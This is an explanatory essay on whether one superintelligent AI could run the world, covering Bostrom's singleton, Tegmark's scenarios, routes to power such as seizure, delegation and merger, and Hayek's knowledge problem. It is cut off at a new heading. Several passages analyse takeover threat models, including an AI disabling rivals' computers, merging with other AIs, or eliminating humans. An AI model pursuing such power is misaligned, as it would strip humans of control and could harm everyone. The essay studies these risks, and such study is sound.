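# Could one superintelligent AI run the world? The "AI God" and singleton scenarios and the limits of perception and control

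## What are the "AI God" and singleton scenarios?

The "AI God" and singleton scenarios describe long-term futures in which one agency has the final say over everything important in a civilisation. In the best-known of them, that agency is a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans and human organisations at nearly all cognitive work but still obeys physical law. Writers have imagined it in very different roles, from quietly stopping dangerous technologies to running the whole of economic life. All of these scenarios raise the practical question of whether one AI could act as a civilisation's decision hub, a central system that receives information and makes decisions for the whole society. "Control" here means the AI's control over the world, not human control over AI, which is a separate problem with its own literature.

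People who build AI now discuss the prospect in public. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported a post in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and argued against any "handover" of society to AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) argues that power centralises once information and decisions pass through one AI, and that it then becomes critical who designs, trains and controls the system. If that is right, a society could come to rely on one AI for its decisions without any formal handover, by habitually giving it one task after another, and people might control that AI.

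### Bostrom's definition of a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short note that a journal published in 2006. He borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, and used it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, but several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) still relies on this definition.

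A singleton does not have to involve a machine. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, and Bostrom even allows for a singleton without a government. For example, a moral code might require its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people have adopted the code and can check who complies, the remaining holdouts benefit from joining, and the code may spread until it is universal. It counts as a singleton if it prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party's sensible choice leads to an outcome that all of them would rather avoid. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind.

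A singleton does not have to be monolithic. It could contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide its policies themselves. A superintelligent machine at the top might do little beyond guaranteeing security, and people would hardly notice it in daily life. Bostrom calls it "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions". He warns against assuming that it would be rigid or prone to micromanaging, like large human bureaucracies.

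Later writers sometimes leave out this point. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a proposal for aligning advanced AI with human interests, presents Bostrom's singleton as a centralised intelligence that dominates all decision-making. It objects that rigid top-down control creates pressure for its own overthrow, and that robust intelligence in nature tends to be built from decentralised parts. This objection may well hold against a machine that issues every instruction itself, but it does not apply to a singleton that leaves almost everything to the people and institutions below it.

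Bostrom's broad definition covers what an agency is able to do, not what it actually does, so it doesn't specify how much an AI would have to know to be a singleton. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a wiki entry on an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, adds that a singleton need not support a civilisation and might destroy it on coming to power.

A singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and Bostrom acknowledges the danger of a bad one. When a state today adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and more successful neighbours offer a model for reform. A singleton would have no competitors or neighbours to help correct its mistakes, unless it deliberately preserved different societies within itself. This makes it more important to know how good its information and forecasts could be.

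### The god scenario and its appeal

Most people who worry about an all-controlling AI have something more specific in mind than Bostrom's category. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Michael Wulfsohn (2018) described the scenario that had come to dominate his own thinking. In it, an intelligence explosion (a rapid, runaway growth in machine intelligence) suddenly produces a superintelligent machine, probably within a few decades. The machine's abilities exceed those of humans in ways that humans can neither imagine nor counter, and it has complete power over humanity. The outcome is salvation, extinction or something worse. The god scenario therefore specifies who rules, how the ruler gains power and how much it does, all of which Bostrom leaves open.

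Wulfsohn would have put the probability of this future at much less than 50%, but it dominated his thinking, and other possibilities "felt much less real". He gives several reasons. He liked science fiction, and whenever he tried to dismiss the idea as science fiction, he could not rule out any of its key components. He valued intelligence highly, so the thought of a mind so far above his own both terrified and thrilled him, somewhat as Superman's abilities thrill an audience. A funny video of a dog barking at its reflection became, for him, a grim analogy for humanity's future helplessness. He had first read about the idea in a very engaging blog post, his profession had accustomed him to improbable but serious threats, and Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had all voiced concern.

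The idea lost some of its hold on Wulfsohn when he began to study AI safety as a global public good (a benefit that every country enjoys whether or not it pays). This work made him think through futures in which no single machine takes over. Progress might be slow enough that no singleton forms. Human minds might be able to understand anything a machine can, given enough time, in which case the comparison between humans and animals would be misleading. He came to think it most likely that several world powers would gain advanced AI at effectively the same time and keep control of it. He also admits that he had started to want these alternatives to be true.

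Wulfsohn is describing only his own introspection, and he says he has no basis for concluding that the scenario has distorted decisions in the effective altruism community, where much of the concern about AI risk arose. The scenario's appeal is also not evidence against it. But there is some support for suspecting that the image of one supreme machine influences AI research and forecasting. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, point out that benchmarks rank single models, that forecasters give dates for "the" first artificial general intelligence, and that most research on aligning AI with human goals assumes one system to align. They argue that diverse teams of AI agents would make better discoveries than one superintelligent agent could. Religious vocabulary also persists. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*,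 sums up the mood of Silicon Valley as "God or Godzilla".

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines many AIs rather than a single godlike one. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as countless highly intelligent models that use computers, work for weeks without supervision and cooperate with one another. These models would still make up a singleton if they all answered to one authority that nobody could challenge. Five separate godlike machines in five rival countries would not, because a singleton needs a single final authority, however many minds it contains.

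### Intelligence, knowledge and power

The god scenario combines several qualities that should be considered separately, and the first is intelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a public appeal against a rush to build such systems, describes them as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The definition at the start of this section is more demanding, because a decision hub would have to outperform ministries, markets and firms as well as individual experts. Both definitions compare the machine with human beings, and neither implies that it would have information nobody has recorded or measured.

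Recent US government usage has confused the term "superintelligence". The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The full text, printed in the Hindustan Times's *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026), keeps the existing legal definition of AI for the time being, so a federal paper on "Super Intelligence" may concern ordinary software. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), Trump has said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory, though a binding rule could face legal challenges.

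The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of why knowledge is different from intelligence. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the facts needed to allocate resources well never come together in a single mind. They exist as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate individuals. An example of this dispersed knowledge is a baker knowing that the school round the corner will close on Thursday and that one of her ovens burns the loaves at the back. Some of what she knows is also tacit, meaning that she uses it but cannot fully put it into words, like the feel of dough that needs another ten minutes. Hayek also wrote that only individuals themselves know how much their various ends matter to them.

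Power over the world consists of three abilities. Perception is obtaining information about the current state of the world. Prediction is using that information to work out what will happen, including what would happen under each of several possible actions. Control is bringing about an intended result. The definition of AI in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* makes similar distinctions. It lists perceiving an environment and turning those perceptions into models as separate operations, and it distinguishes predictions from decisions that influence the environment.

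Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on AI risk, define intelligence as a combination of prediction and control, which they call steering. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on their website, compares this to defining an engine by what it does, whatever its parts. Reason magazine's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the definition assumes its conclusion, because it makes any sufficiently intelligent system a world-shaping agent by definition. Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take, but it cannot clear the traffic. Steering also requires feedback, memory, persistent goals and actuators, the parts through which a system acts on its surroundings.

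The objection is conceptually sound, and it is also possible to steer something without being able to predict it. A parent can usually calm a crying child without being able to say when it will next cry. But the objection is less reassuring about actual machines, because developers can supply the missing parts, and Amodei describes his geniuses as already having computers and internet access. Whether an AI can steer therefore depends on what its builders, or the AI itself, connect it to, and a high score on cognitive tasks isn't enough to show that it can.

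### Four versions of the scenario

How much of each ability an AI needs depends on its job, which differs across four versions of the scenario. A guarding AI blocks rivals and threats, a directing AI sets major policies, a planning AI makes the everyday decisions about who gets what, and an all-powerful AI knows and controls everything.

| Version | Must perceive | Must predict | Must control | Example |
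|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding | Signs of rival AIs, dangerous weapons and attacks on itself | Which projects could become a threat, and roughly when | Enough force or access to halt them | Stopping a rival AI project |
| Directing | Broad conditions such as output, emissions and disease | The approximate effects of a policy on large populations | Laws, taxes, budgets and their enforcement | Setting a worldwide carbon tax |
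| Planning | Local stocks, skills and wants, with constant updates | Supply and demand, place by place and day by day | The instructions that firms and households follow | Setting every bakery's flour order |
| All-powerful | Everything that could affect any outcome | The exact course of events, far ahead | Every outcome | Arranging for two strangers to meet on a chosen street in ten years' time |

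The table understates how much more an AI would need to know to supply the world's bakeries than to stop a rival project. To stop a rival, the AI has to find the project, judge that it might become dangerous, and then cut its power supply, break into its computers or send someone to shut it down. It can remain ignorant of nearly everything else on Earth. It can also tolerate false alarms, since closing ten harmless laboratories along with the dangerous one is unjust to their staff but leaves the AI's supremacy intact. Flour orders have to be more accurate, because an order that is too large goes to waste and one that is too small leaves the shelves empty. The right quantity depends on local details such as the school closure and the faulty oven, and the AI would have to work it out for every bakery in the world, every day. Stopping rivals still has its own difficulties with perception, and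 Bostrom notes that wider use of cryptography could make it harder for singletons that rely on strong central control to form.

Bostrom's two powers fall on the lower half of this scale. A singleton's ability to prevent threats to its supremacy is guarding, and its control over taxation and territory is the capacity for directing, whether or not it uses that capacity. An AI that could block every rival but could not collect taxes would not strictly meet his definition. The definition does not require the AI to know about individual businesses.

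The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes well-known scenarios, which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. In the "Gatekeeper" scenario, a superintelligence interferes only as much as it must to prevent the creation of another one, which is guarding. The "Benevolent Dictator" runs society and enforces strict rules that most people accept, which is at least directing. The "Protector God" is nearly omniscient and omnipotent, like the all-knowing intellect that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined but with the power to act, and it hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Bostrom's quiet enforcer would also go unnoticed, but because it does very little. The two might look the same to ordinary people, yet they differ greatly in what the machine would have to know.

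Tegmark's list also includes scenarios in which no superintelligence rules. In "1984", a human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research and permanently halts progress towards superintelligence. In "Enslaved God", humans confine a superintelligence and decide how to use what it produces.

An AI with a modest job can still have large consequences. Destroying a society, or holding a veto over it, takes far less knowledge than running it well. Under the Gatekeeper, technological progress stops for good. In "Conquerors", the AI regards humans as a threat or a waste of resources and gets rid of them, so it never has to learn what they want.

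## Why might one AI end up in charge?

A guarding AI doesn't need to know about most of the world, but it does need to get ahead of everyone who could stop it. The best-known argument that a single AI would get that far ahead starts from machines that improve themselves. Other arguments start from the way power accumulates, problems that may need a single authority, and the history of human societies. Each argument has its own premises, so a reader can reject one and keep the rest.

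### The argument from self-improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether the first project to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all others.

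Whether one AI ends up in charge depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, compared with the gap between the leading project and the next. If the transition takes a week and the runner-up is six months behind, the leader will finish long before anyone else starts. If it takes thirty years, several projects will probably reach superintelligence at about the same time. Between these extremes, either outcome is possible. According to a blogger's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, a lead of months might give the first superintelligence enough time to deal with its rivals and establish a singleton.

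Even after a rapid gain in ability, the leader would have to turn its research ability into power over others before they reacted, for instance by breaking into rivals' computers or inventing weapons they could not counter. It would also have to choose to do so. In his 2005 note, Bostrom claims only that an agency with such a lead could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its security. A company that obeyed its government, or an AI whose goals gave it no reason to interfere with other projects, might be able to dominate but never do so.

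### Arguments without an intelligence explosion

Power tends to reinforce itself. An essay in the magazine Palladium rejects the singleton idea but sets out this part of the case for it. Stronger agents can dominate weaker ones up to the limits of technology and organisation, and those limits tend to favour scale, so with advanced enough technology a single power would dominate the world. AI companies may already benefit from a mild form of this, since a company with a better model can earn more, buy more chips and train a better model still. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economic loop of this kind alongside a technological loop, in which research in one field raises productivity in others. It finds that these loops can offset the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find.

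But a self-reinforcing lead need not grow without limit. Large organisations lose efficiency, a firm that dominates web search may fail at social networks, and weaker powers form alliances against a strong one. Technology also sometimes favours the defender. A country with a few nuclear missiles that can survive an attack can deter a much richer enemy. The argument therefore holds only if AI can overcome such defences as well as make the strong stronger.

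The coordination argument gives a reason to want a singleton. Bostrom thinks that arms races and some other global problems may be unsolvable as long as the world has many independent powers with none above them. He worries, for example, about a race to colonise space. In a model of such a race by the economist Robin Hanson, competitors burn up resources that they could have shared. Evolution is another problem, because open competition favours the people, firms or machines that are best at spreading, whether or not anything about them is worth having. A singleton could change what competition rewards.

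A need for central authority does not guarantee that one will form. Bostrom suggests that public support could build as these problems become more visible, and that a catastrophe could speed this up, as two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Neither body could overrule its strongest members, so even the world wars produced only a weak central authority. Countries have also solved some global problems without one. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, they phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The argument for a central authority is most convincing for dangers where one defector could ruin everybody before inspectors caught it. Bostrom also acknowledges drawbacks, including extra bureaucracy and the risks of one nation trying to create a singleton by force. If people judge that these outweigh the benefits, their resistance may prevent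 a singleton from forming.

Bostrom argues from history that human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and that if this trend continues, it leads to a single world order. The trend has had large reversals. Empires have broken up, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members at its founding in 1945 to 193 today. AI could help the trend along by making it easier to govern at a distance, and so could better surveillance and reliable lie detection. The same tools might make a singleton permanent by stopping internal challenges before they grow. If so, the long-run odds favor a singleton, because it would have to form only once.

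### Seizure, delegation and merger

One route to a single ruling AI is seizure, in which an AI, or the group that controls it, uses a decisive strategic advantage to impose its rule on everyone else. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a rapid acceleration could turn small gaps in technical skill into large gaps in power over the world. They imagine Anthropic or the US government with capabilities vastly superior to anyone else's. In that case people would be in charge at first, and the AI would rule only if they lost control of it or handed power to it.

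In delegation, people and governments give an AI system authority because they expect better results. This requires neither a lead over rivals nor a hostile act. It can happen through an open agreement, as in Bostrom's scenario of growing public support, or piece by piece, which *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* predicts will have a centralising effect.

Suppose two rival states let an AI system check compliance with an arms treaty because neither trusts the other's inspectors. Later they let it order inspections, since their joint committee takes weeks to agree on one, and eventually they let it impose penalties. After twenty years, neither state has staff who could do the work, and leaving the arrangement would look like preparation for war. This could happen without a superintelligence. But for delegation to produce a singleton, every major power would have to choose the same system.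 If fifty governments each relied on their own national AI, they would have delegated a great deal without creating a singleton. The major powers would also want to know whether a central AI makes better decisions than the institutions it replaces.

Several AIs could also come to act as one through a merger. Bostrom allows for a peaceful form in which all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept basically the same values, and so act as a single agency in his broad sense. The Palladium essay describes a more deliberate version, in which a group of advanced AIs assembles into "a single super-agent". Believers in the singleton presume this is possible because such AIs could inspect themselves and negotiate much more precisely than humans can.

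Bargaining theory explains why AIs with conflicting goals might want to build a joint successor. Suppose a war between two AIs would destroy a third of the resources they are fighting over, and the stronger AI has a 60% chance of winning what is left. On average, war would bring the stronger AI 40% of the original resources and the weaker one about 27%. If they instead build a successor that devotes 60% of the resources to the stronger AI's goals and 40% to the weaker one's, both do better.

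The bargain works only if both AIs roughly agree on the odds and are confident that the successor will honour the deal. Some alignment researchers hoped that AIs with access to each other's source code could each prove that the other would cooperate. According to the Palladium essay, attempts at such proofs run into mathematical limits on systems that reason about themselves. AIs might settle for less than proof, as states do when they sign treaties and rely on inspections. Nobody has observed powerful AIs merge in this way, and a merged AI might not stay unified.

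### The case for many AIs

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson doubted that one project would ever get so far ahead. He argued that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, which firms sell, copy and build on, so the whole economy improves together and a single team could hardly out-innovate everyone else. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was different, because human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have reached the Moon. He thought a machine that could redesign itself might make a comparable jump inside one laboratory.

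The engineer Eric Drexler proposed another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), describing advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each with a limited job such as translating a text, designing a chip or checking a proof. Together, the services could do the work people expect of a superintelligence, including developing better services, although none of them would have plans for the world as a whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that self-improvement can run through a mixture of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure, and does not require one AI that rewrites its own code. Singer and Garzino Demo's argument that diverse teams of agents would make better discoveries also favours this picture.

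*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarises and then challenges the view that the arrival of advanced AI should resemble the Industrial Revolution. On this view, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, so growth should be continuous and spread across many projects by trade and theft. Other projects would always be only slightly behind the frontrunner, and coalitions would form to counterbalance it.

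Kokotajlo replies that gradual progress can still end in domination. He argues by analogy to historical cases and presents this as one argument among many at best. The Industrial Revolution, for example, took decades, but by the 1840s it had given Britain steam-powered warships that Qing China could not match. A leading project can also keep its own discoveries secret while it buys or copies everyone else's, and its lead may then grow for as long as its money lasts.

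Drexler's picture has a different weakness. Splitting the work among many programs doesn't determine who controls them. If thousands of specialised agents improve one another inside one company's data centres, and the results stay there, the company could gain a decisive strategic advantage without building a single unified mind. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how quickly discoveries leak. Rivals will stay close if staff change employers, thieves copy models and products reveal how they work. A leader that can prevent all this has a much better chance of pulling far ahead.

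### How large are the leads today?

Only the seizure route depends on a runaway lead, and current leads are short. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models held the top spot, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

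The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, but it counts changes between models, and a company's new model often replaces its own earlier one. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so the company led for 194 days in a row. The website Globaia, which uses more recent data from Epoch, counts 12 changes between laboratories since GPT-4. Some of the 17 changes are also within the index's margin of error.

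More recent releases continue the pattern. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a coding benchmark, while Gemini stays ahead on a test of business workflows. By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and ranked second on a separate index from Artificial Analysis (2026).

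Projects further back are only months behind. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The average gap is six months if the open model must outscore the older closed model, rather than come close enough that the difference could be noise. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories do not always release their most capable systems. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

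None of this suggests that any project is already beyond its competitors' reach. But Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so a four-month lead now represents almost twice as much progress.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress in AI would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would speed up even without more human researchers or more computing power from outside. They model a loop in which research effort produces more efficient algorithms, efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and capable AI adds to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

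(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

If the product is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, growth gradually dwindles unless people keep adding researchers or chips. Good's conclusion therefore does not follow automatically. Machines could take over all AI research, and progress could still slow if each new idea were sufficiently harder to find than the last.

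The paper uses existing estimates for two of the three terms. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, on a scale based on Epoch's index. The remaining term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

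The actual figure appears to be below the threshold of 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still doubtful that AI benefited engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and reaching 15% would have required roughly a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, in which case the true figure would be even lower.

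They also expect the figure to be rising, because recent models help researchers far more than early ones did, and an average over 16 points hides this. The threshold is also uncertain. The paper cites another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If nothing else changed, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the fourfold gain would then be enough. But other things probably have changed, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a research note published by METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

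Other evidence is mixed too. In a comparison of research decisions in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But laboratories may run short of data, money or computing power for experiments, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In August 2025 the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, gave an 8% chance.

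### What would change once the loop closed

A lead of seven weeks is small at today's pace, but its value depends on how fast AI is improving. If two laboratories follow the same path seven weeks apart, and the ability of their systems doubles every year, the leader is about 10% ahead. If a strong feedback loop shortened the doubling time to two weeks, ability would double three and a half times in seven weeks, and the leader's systems would be about eleven times as capable. The second laboratory would still be seven weeks behind and improving as fast as the leader had. So the turnover at the top of Epoch's index since 2024 is weak evidence about what would happen during a self-sustaining acceleration.

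The doubling time may not fall that far. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can shoot up towards infinity at a definite date only if the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes, rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without shooting up in this way. The follower has time to react if every improvement requires months of training and experiments, but may have very little if an AI can find, test and install an improvement within a day.

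The measured leads also depend on companies releasing their models. A release lets competitors study the model, and the index can only score models with enough public results. A company whose progress was rapidly accelerating would have good reasons to keep its best system for its own research. The public rankings might then show a close race even though that company had pulled well ahead.

Even a very large lead in capability would not guarantee a decisive strategic advantage. Spies could steal the leading model, or a government could take over the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues also think that in the near term an acceleration is more likely to be confined to work that computers can easily check, such as mathematics and software. An AI far ahead in those fields might be no better than its rivals at running a factory or winning over a government. But skill in software could be enough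 for a guarding AI if it could disable the computers its rivals depend on.

If the race stays close, one AI could still end up in charge by agreement. Rivals of similar strength have the most to fear from an arms race, because none can expect an easy victory. That gives them a stronger reason to merge, or to hand authority to a common system, than they would have if one were clearly ahead.

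## Can a central decider collect the knowledge it needs?

An AI that had beaten its rivals, or that the major powers had agreed to put in charge, would still have to find out what was happening in the world. A planning AI would need by far the most information. Economists argued between the 1920s and the 1940s about whether any central authority could collect that much. They had human officials in mind, and some of their arguments depend more than others on human limits.

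### The socialist calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that if the community owns all the means of production, planners cannot add up what a project costs or compare the cost with the benefit. He accepted that people could still trade consumer goods for money, and that the authorities might know exactly which goods people needed most. But nobody would buy or sell capital goods, such as machines, iron and railway track, which are used to make other things, so planners would have no market prices for them to use in their calculations.

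Mises gives the example of a new railway. It would make some transport cheaper, but it would use labour, iron, coal and machinery that could have gone into something else. A planner cannot subtract tonnes of coal from hours of work without a common unit. Many socialists proposed labour time as the unit, and Mises replied with a calculation. Suppose a unit of some scarce raw material takes an hour to produce. One product needs eight hours of work and two units of the material, while another needs nine hours and one unit. Both come to ten hours of labour, although the first uses twice as much of the material.

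Mises also thought that state enterprises could not create real prices by trading with one another. He argued that a price could form between a coal syndicate and an iron syndicate only if each owned its means of production, and then the system would no longer be socialist. He accepted that an unchanging economy could keep repeating the pattern it had inherited from the market, but he did not believe such an economy could exist.

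The Polish economist Oskar Lange rejected the claim that prices require private owners. In the scheme he set out in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), a planning board announces the prices. Friedman's *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy* explains that households choose their purchases and jobs freely. Managers treat the announced prices as given. In a later summary, Lange wrote that the board could start from arbitrary prices, raising each one when demand exceeds supply and lowering it when supply exceeds demand. If factories want 110 tonnes of steel at £500 a tonne and the mills offer only 90, the board raises the price to £520 and keeps adjusting it until the two amounts match.

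In *Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics* (1937), the economist Abba Lerner proposed that managers expand output until the price equals marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Suppose a loaf of bread sells for £2 but another would use only £1 of resources, while a bag of rice sells for £1.50 and costs £1.50 to produce. Some people will buy the rice even though they would rather have bread, which takes fewer resources to make. Setting the price of bread at £1 removes this waste. Under this rule, each official also has only a manageable number of things to consider. Lerner accepted that managers would sometimes misjudge the future, but he thought only better foresight could prevent this.

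Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* was partly a reply to Lange and Lerner. He wrote that if one mind had all the relevant information, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. He conceded that it was "just conceptually possible" that such a mind might reach the same solution as a market. His objection is therefore about how the information gets to the planner, and making the planner more intelligent does not answer it.

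Hayek thought prices solve the problem by letting people act on facts they have never learned. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes, and the makers of the substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them need to know that a mine has closed, because each can decide what to do from the higher price and what they already know about their own factory.

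Lange's board also relies on prices and leaves production decisions to managers, so Hayek's argument is less damaging to it than to a ministry that tries to collect everything. But the board has to set a price for "steel" as a category, and Hayek pointed out that such categories can hide differences in quality or location that matter for a particular decision. Managers also might not follow the rules. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Hayek had earlier replied to Lange that many controllers would be needed to check the managers' calculations, and that it was unclear what would motivate managers or stop them cheating.

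In 1967 Lange gave a shorter answer, which was to put the equations on a computer and solve them in less than a second. "So what's the trouble?" he asked. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) reopened the separate question of whether a computer could handle equations for a whole economy. But somebody has to supply the numbers first, and they might be missing or wrong for five different reasons.

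### Facts that are local or short-lived

Hayek mentions a shipper who makes his living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail empty or half-full. Knowing that a certain ship has room tonight is useful only until it leaves port. A monthly report would come too late and would combine that ship with hundreds of others. Hayek concludes that this sort of knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics".

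This conclusion depends on how statistical offices worked in 1945. They combined things into categories because no official could read a separate report on every ship. A computer can keep a record for each ship and update it every minute. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) expect AI to move much of this local knowledge to headquarters.

However intelligent it is, an AI in London cannot work out by reasoning alone that an oven in Osaka broke down this morning, but a cheap sensor can report it. Deciding what to measure is harder. This week the baker's order may depend on a nearby school closing on Thursday, which a sensor in the oven won't record, and next week it may depend on a burst water main or a large wedding. An AI could cover more of these cases by collecting more data, at greater expense and with less privacy for everyone. It would always miss a few,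 but better sensors can remove most of this obstacle.

### Skills that people cannot describe

In *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, the economist Lynne Kiesling argues that people cannot explain much of what they know about their work and their wants. Her example, taken from Don Lavoie, is that most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain the physics of keeping it upright. She argues that even sophisticated AI cannot replace people who act on such knowledge.

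She is right that a questionnaire would not capture such knowledge, but a machine can learn a skill without a description of it. Engineers train robots and self-driving cars on recordings of people performing a task, and these systems can pick up patterns that the people could not have put into words. Better inference from behaviour is therefore a remedy for tacit knowledge, at least where there are plenty of examples. It works less well for rare situations, such as rescuing a batch of damp flour, which a baker may have done only twice in thirty years and never on camera.

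A planner can often do without the skill. To allocate flour, an AI needs to know how much good bread a baker gets from each sack, and it can leave her to judge the dough. It would need her skill only if it were going to replace her. Some of her hunches do matter to the plan, such as a feeling that a supplier is about to go out of business. The AI could ask her to rate each supplier out of ten without giving reasons, but then it would depend on her honesty.

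### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Kiesling argues that some knowledge is created only when people make a choice. Few people could say offhand what they would pay for a can of sparkling water. A traveler at an airport, standing next to a free drinking fountain, has to decide whether it is worth $1.99. After a five-mile walk on a hot day, the same person faces a different decision at $1.49. On Kiesling's account, a survey could not collect these valuations in advance because they don't exist until the person faces the choice.

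An AI with records of millions of purchases could probably predict most such choices well, sometimes better than the buyers themselves. But it would have those records only because people had chosen what to buy. Even in Mises's imaginary society, people swap their rations, and the authorities can see from the swaps that a cigar is worth five cigarettes. If an AI banned swapping and delivered what it predicted each household would pick, it would still hear complaints, but it would no longer see what people give up to get something else. As tastes changed, its predictions would depend on increasingly outdated choices. To keep learning what people want, it would have to leave them some real choices.

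Planners also cannot discover preferences about products that do not exist yet. In 1900, for example, nobody had any preferences about television programmes. Lange observed that the television industry created the demand for television sets, and he concluded that planners should take long-term investment out of the market. But planners would lack this knowledge too.

Unlimited intelligence would reduce the number of experiments a society needs, for example by ruling out designs that cannot work, but it could not replace all of them. The effect of a new drug on people with an unusual combination of illnesses depends on details of their bodies that nobody may have measured, and the surest way to learn the effect is to give the drug to some of them and wait. The need for experiments does not rule out central direction, because a central AI could run many trials itself. But it would have to spend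 time and resources on failures, including some ideas that it expected to fail. In a market, such ideas get tried without anyone planning it, because investors disagree about what will work.

### People with a reason to misreport

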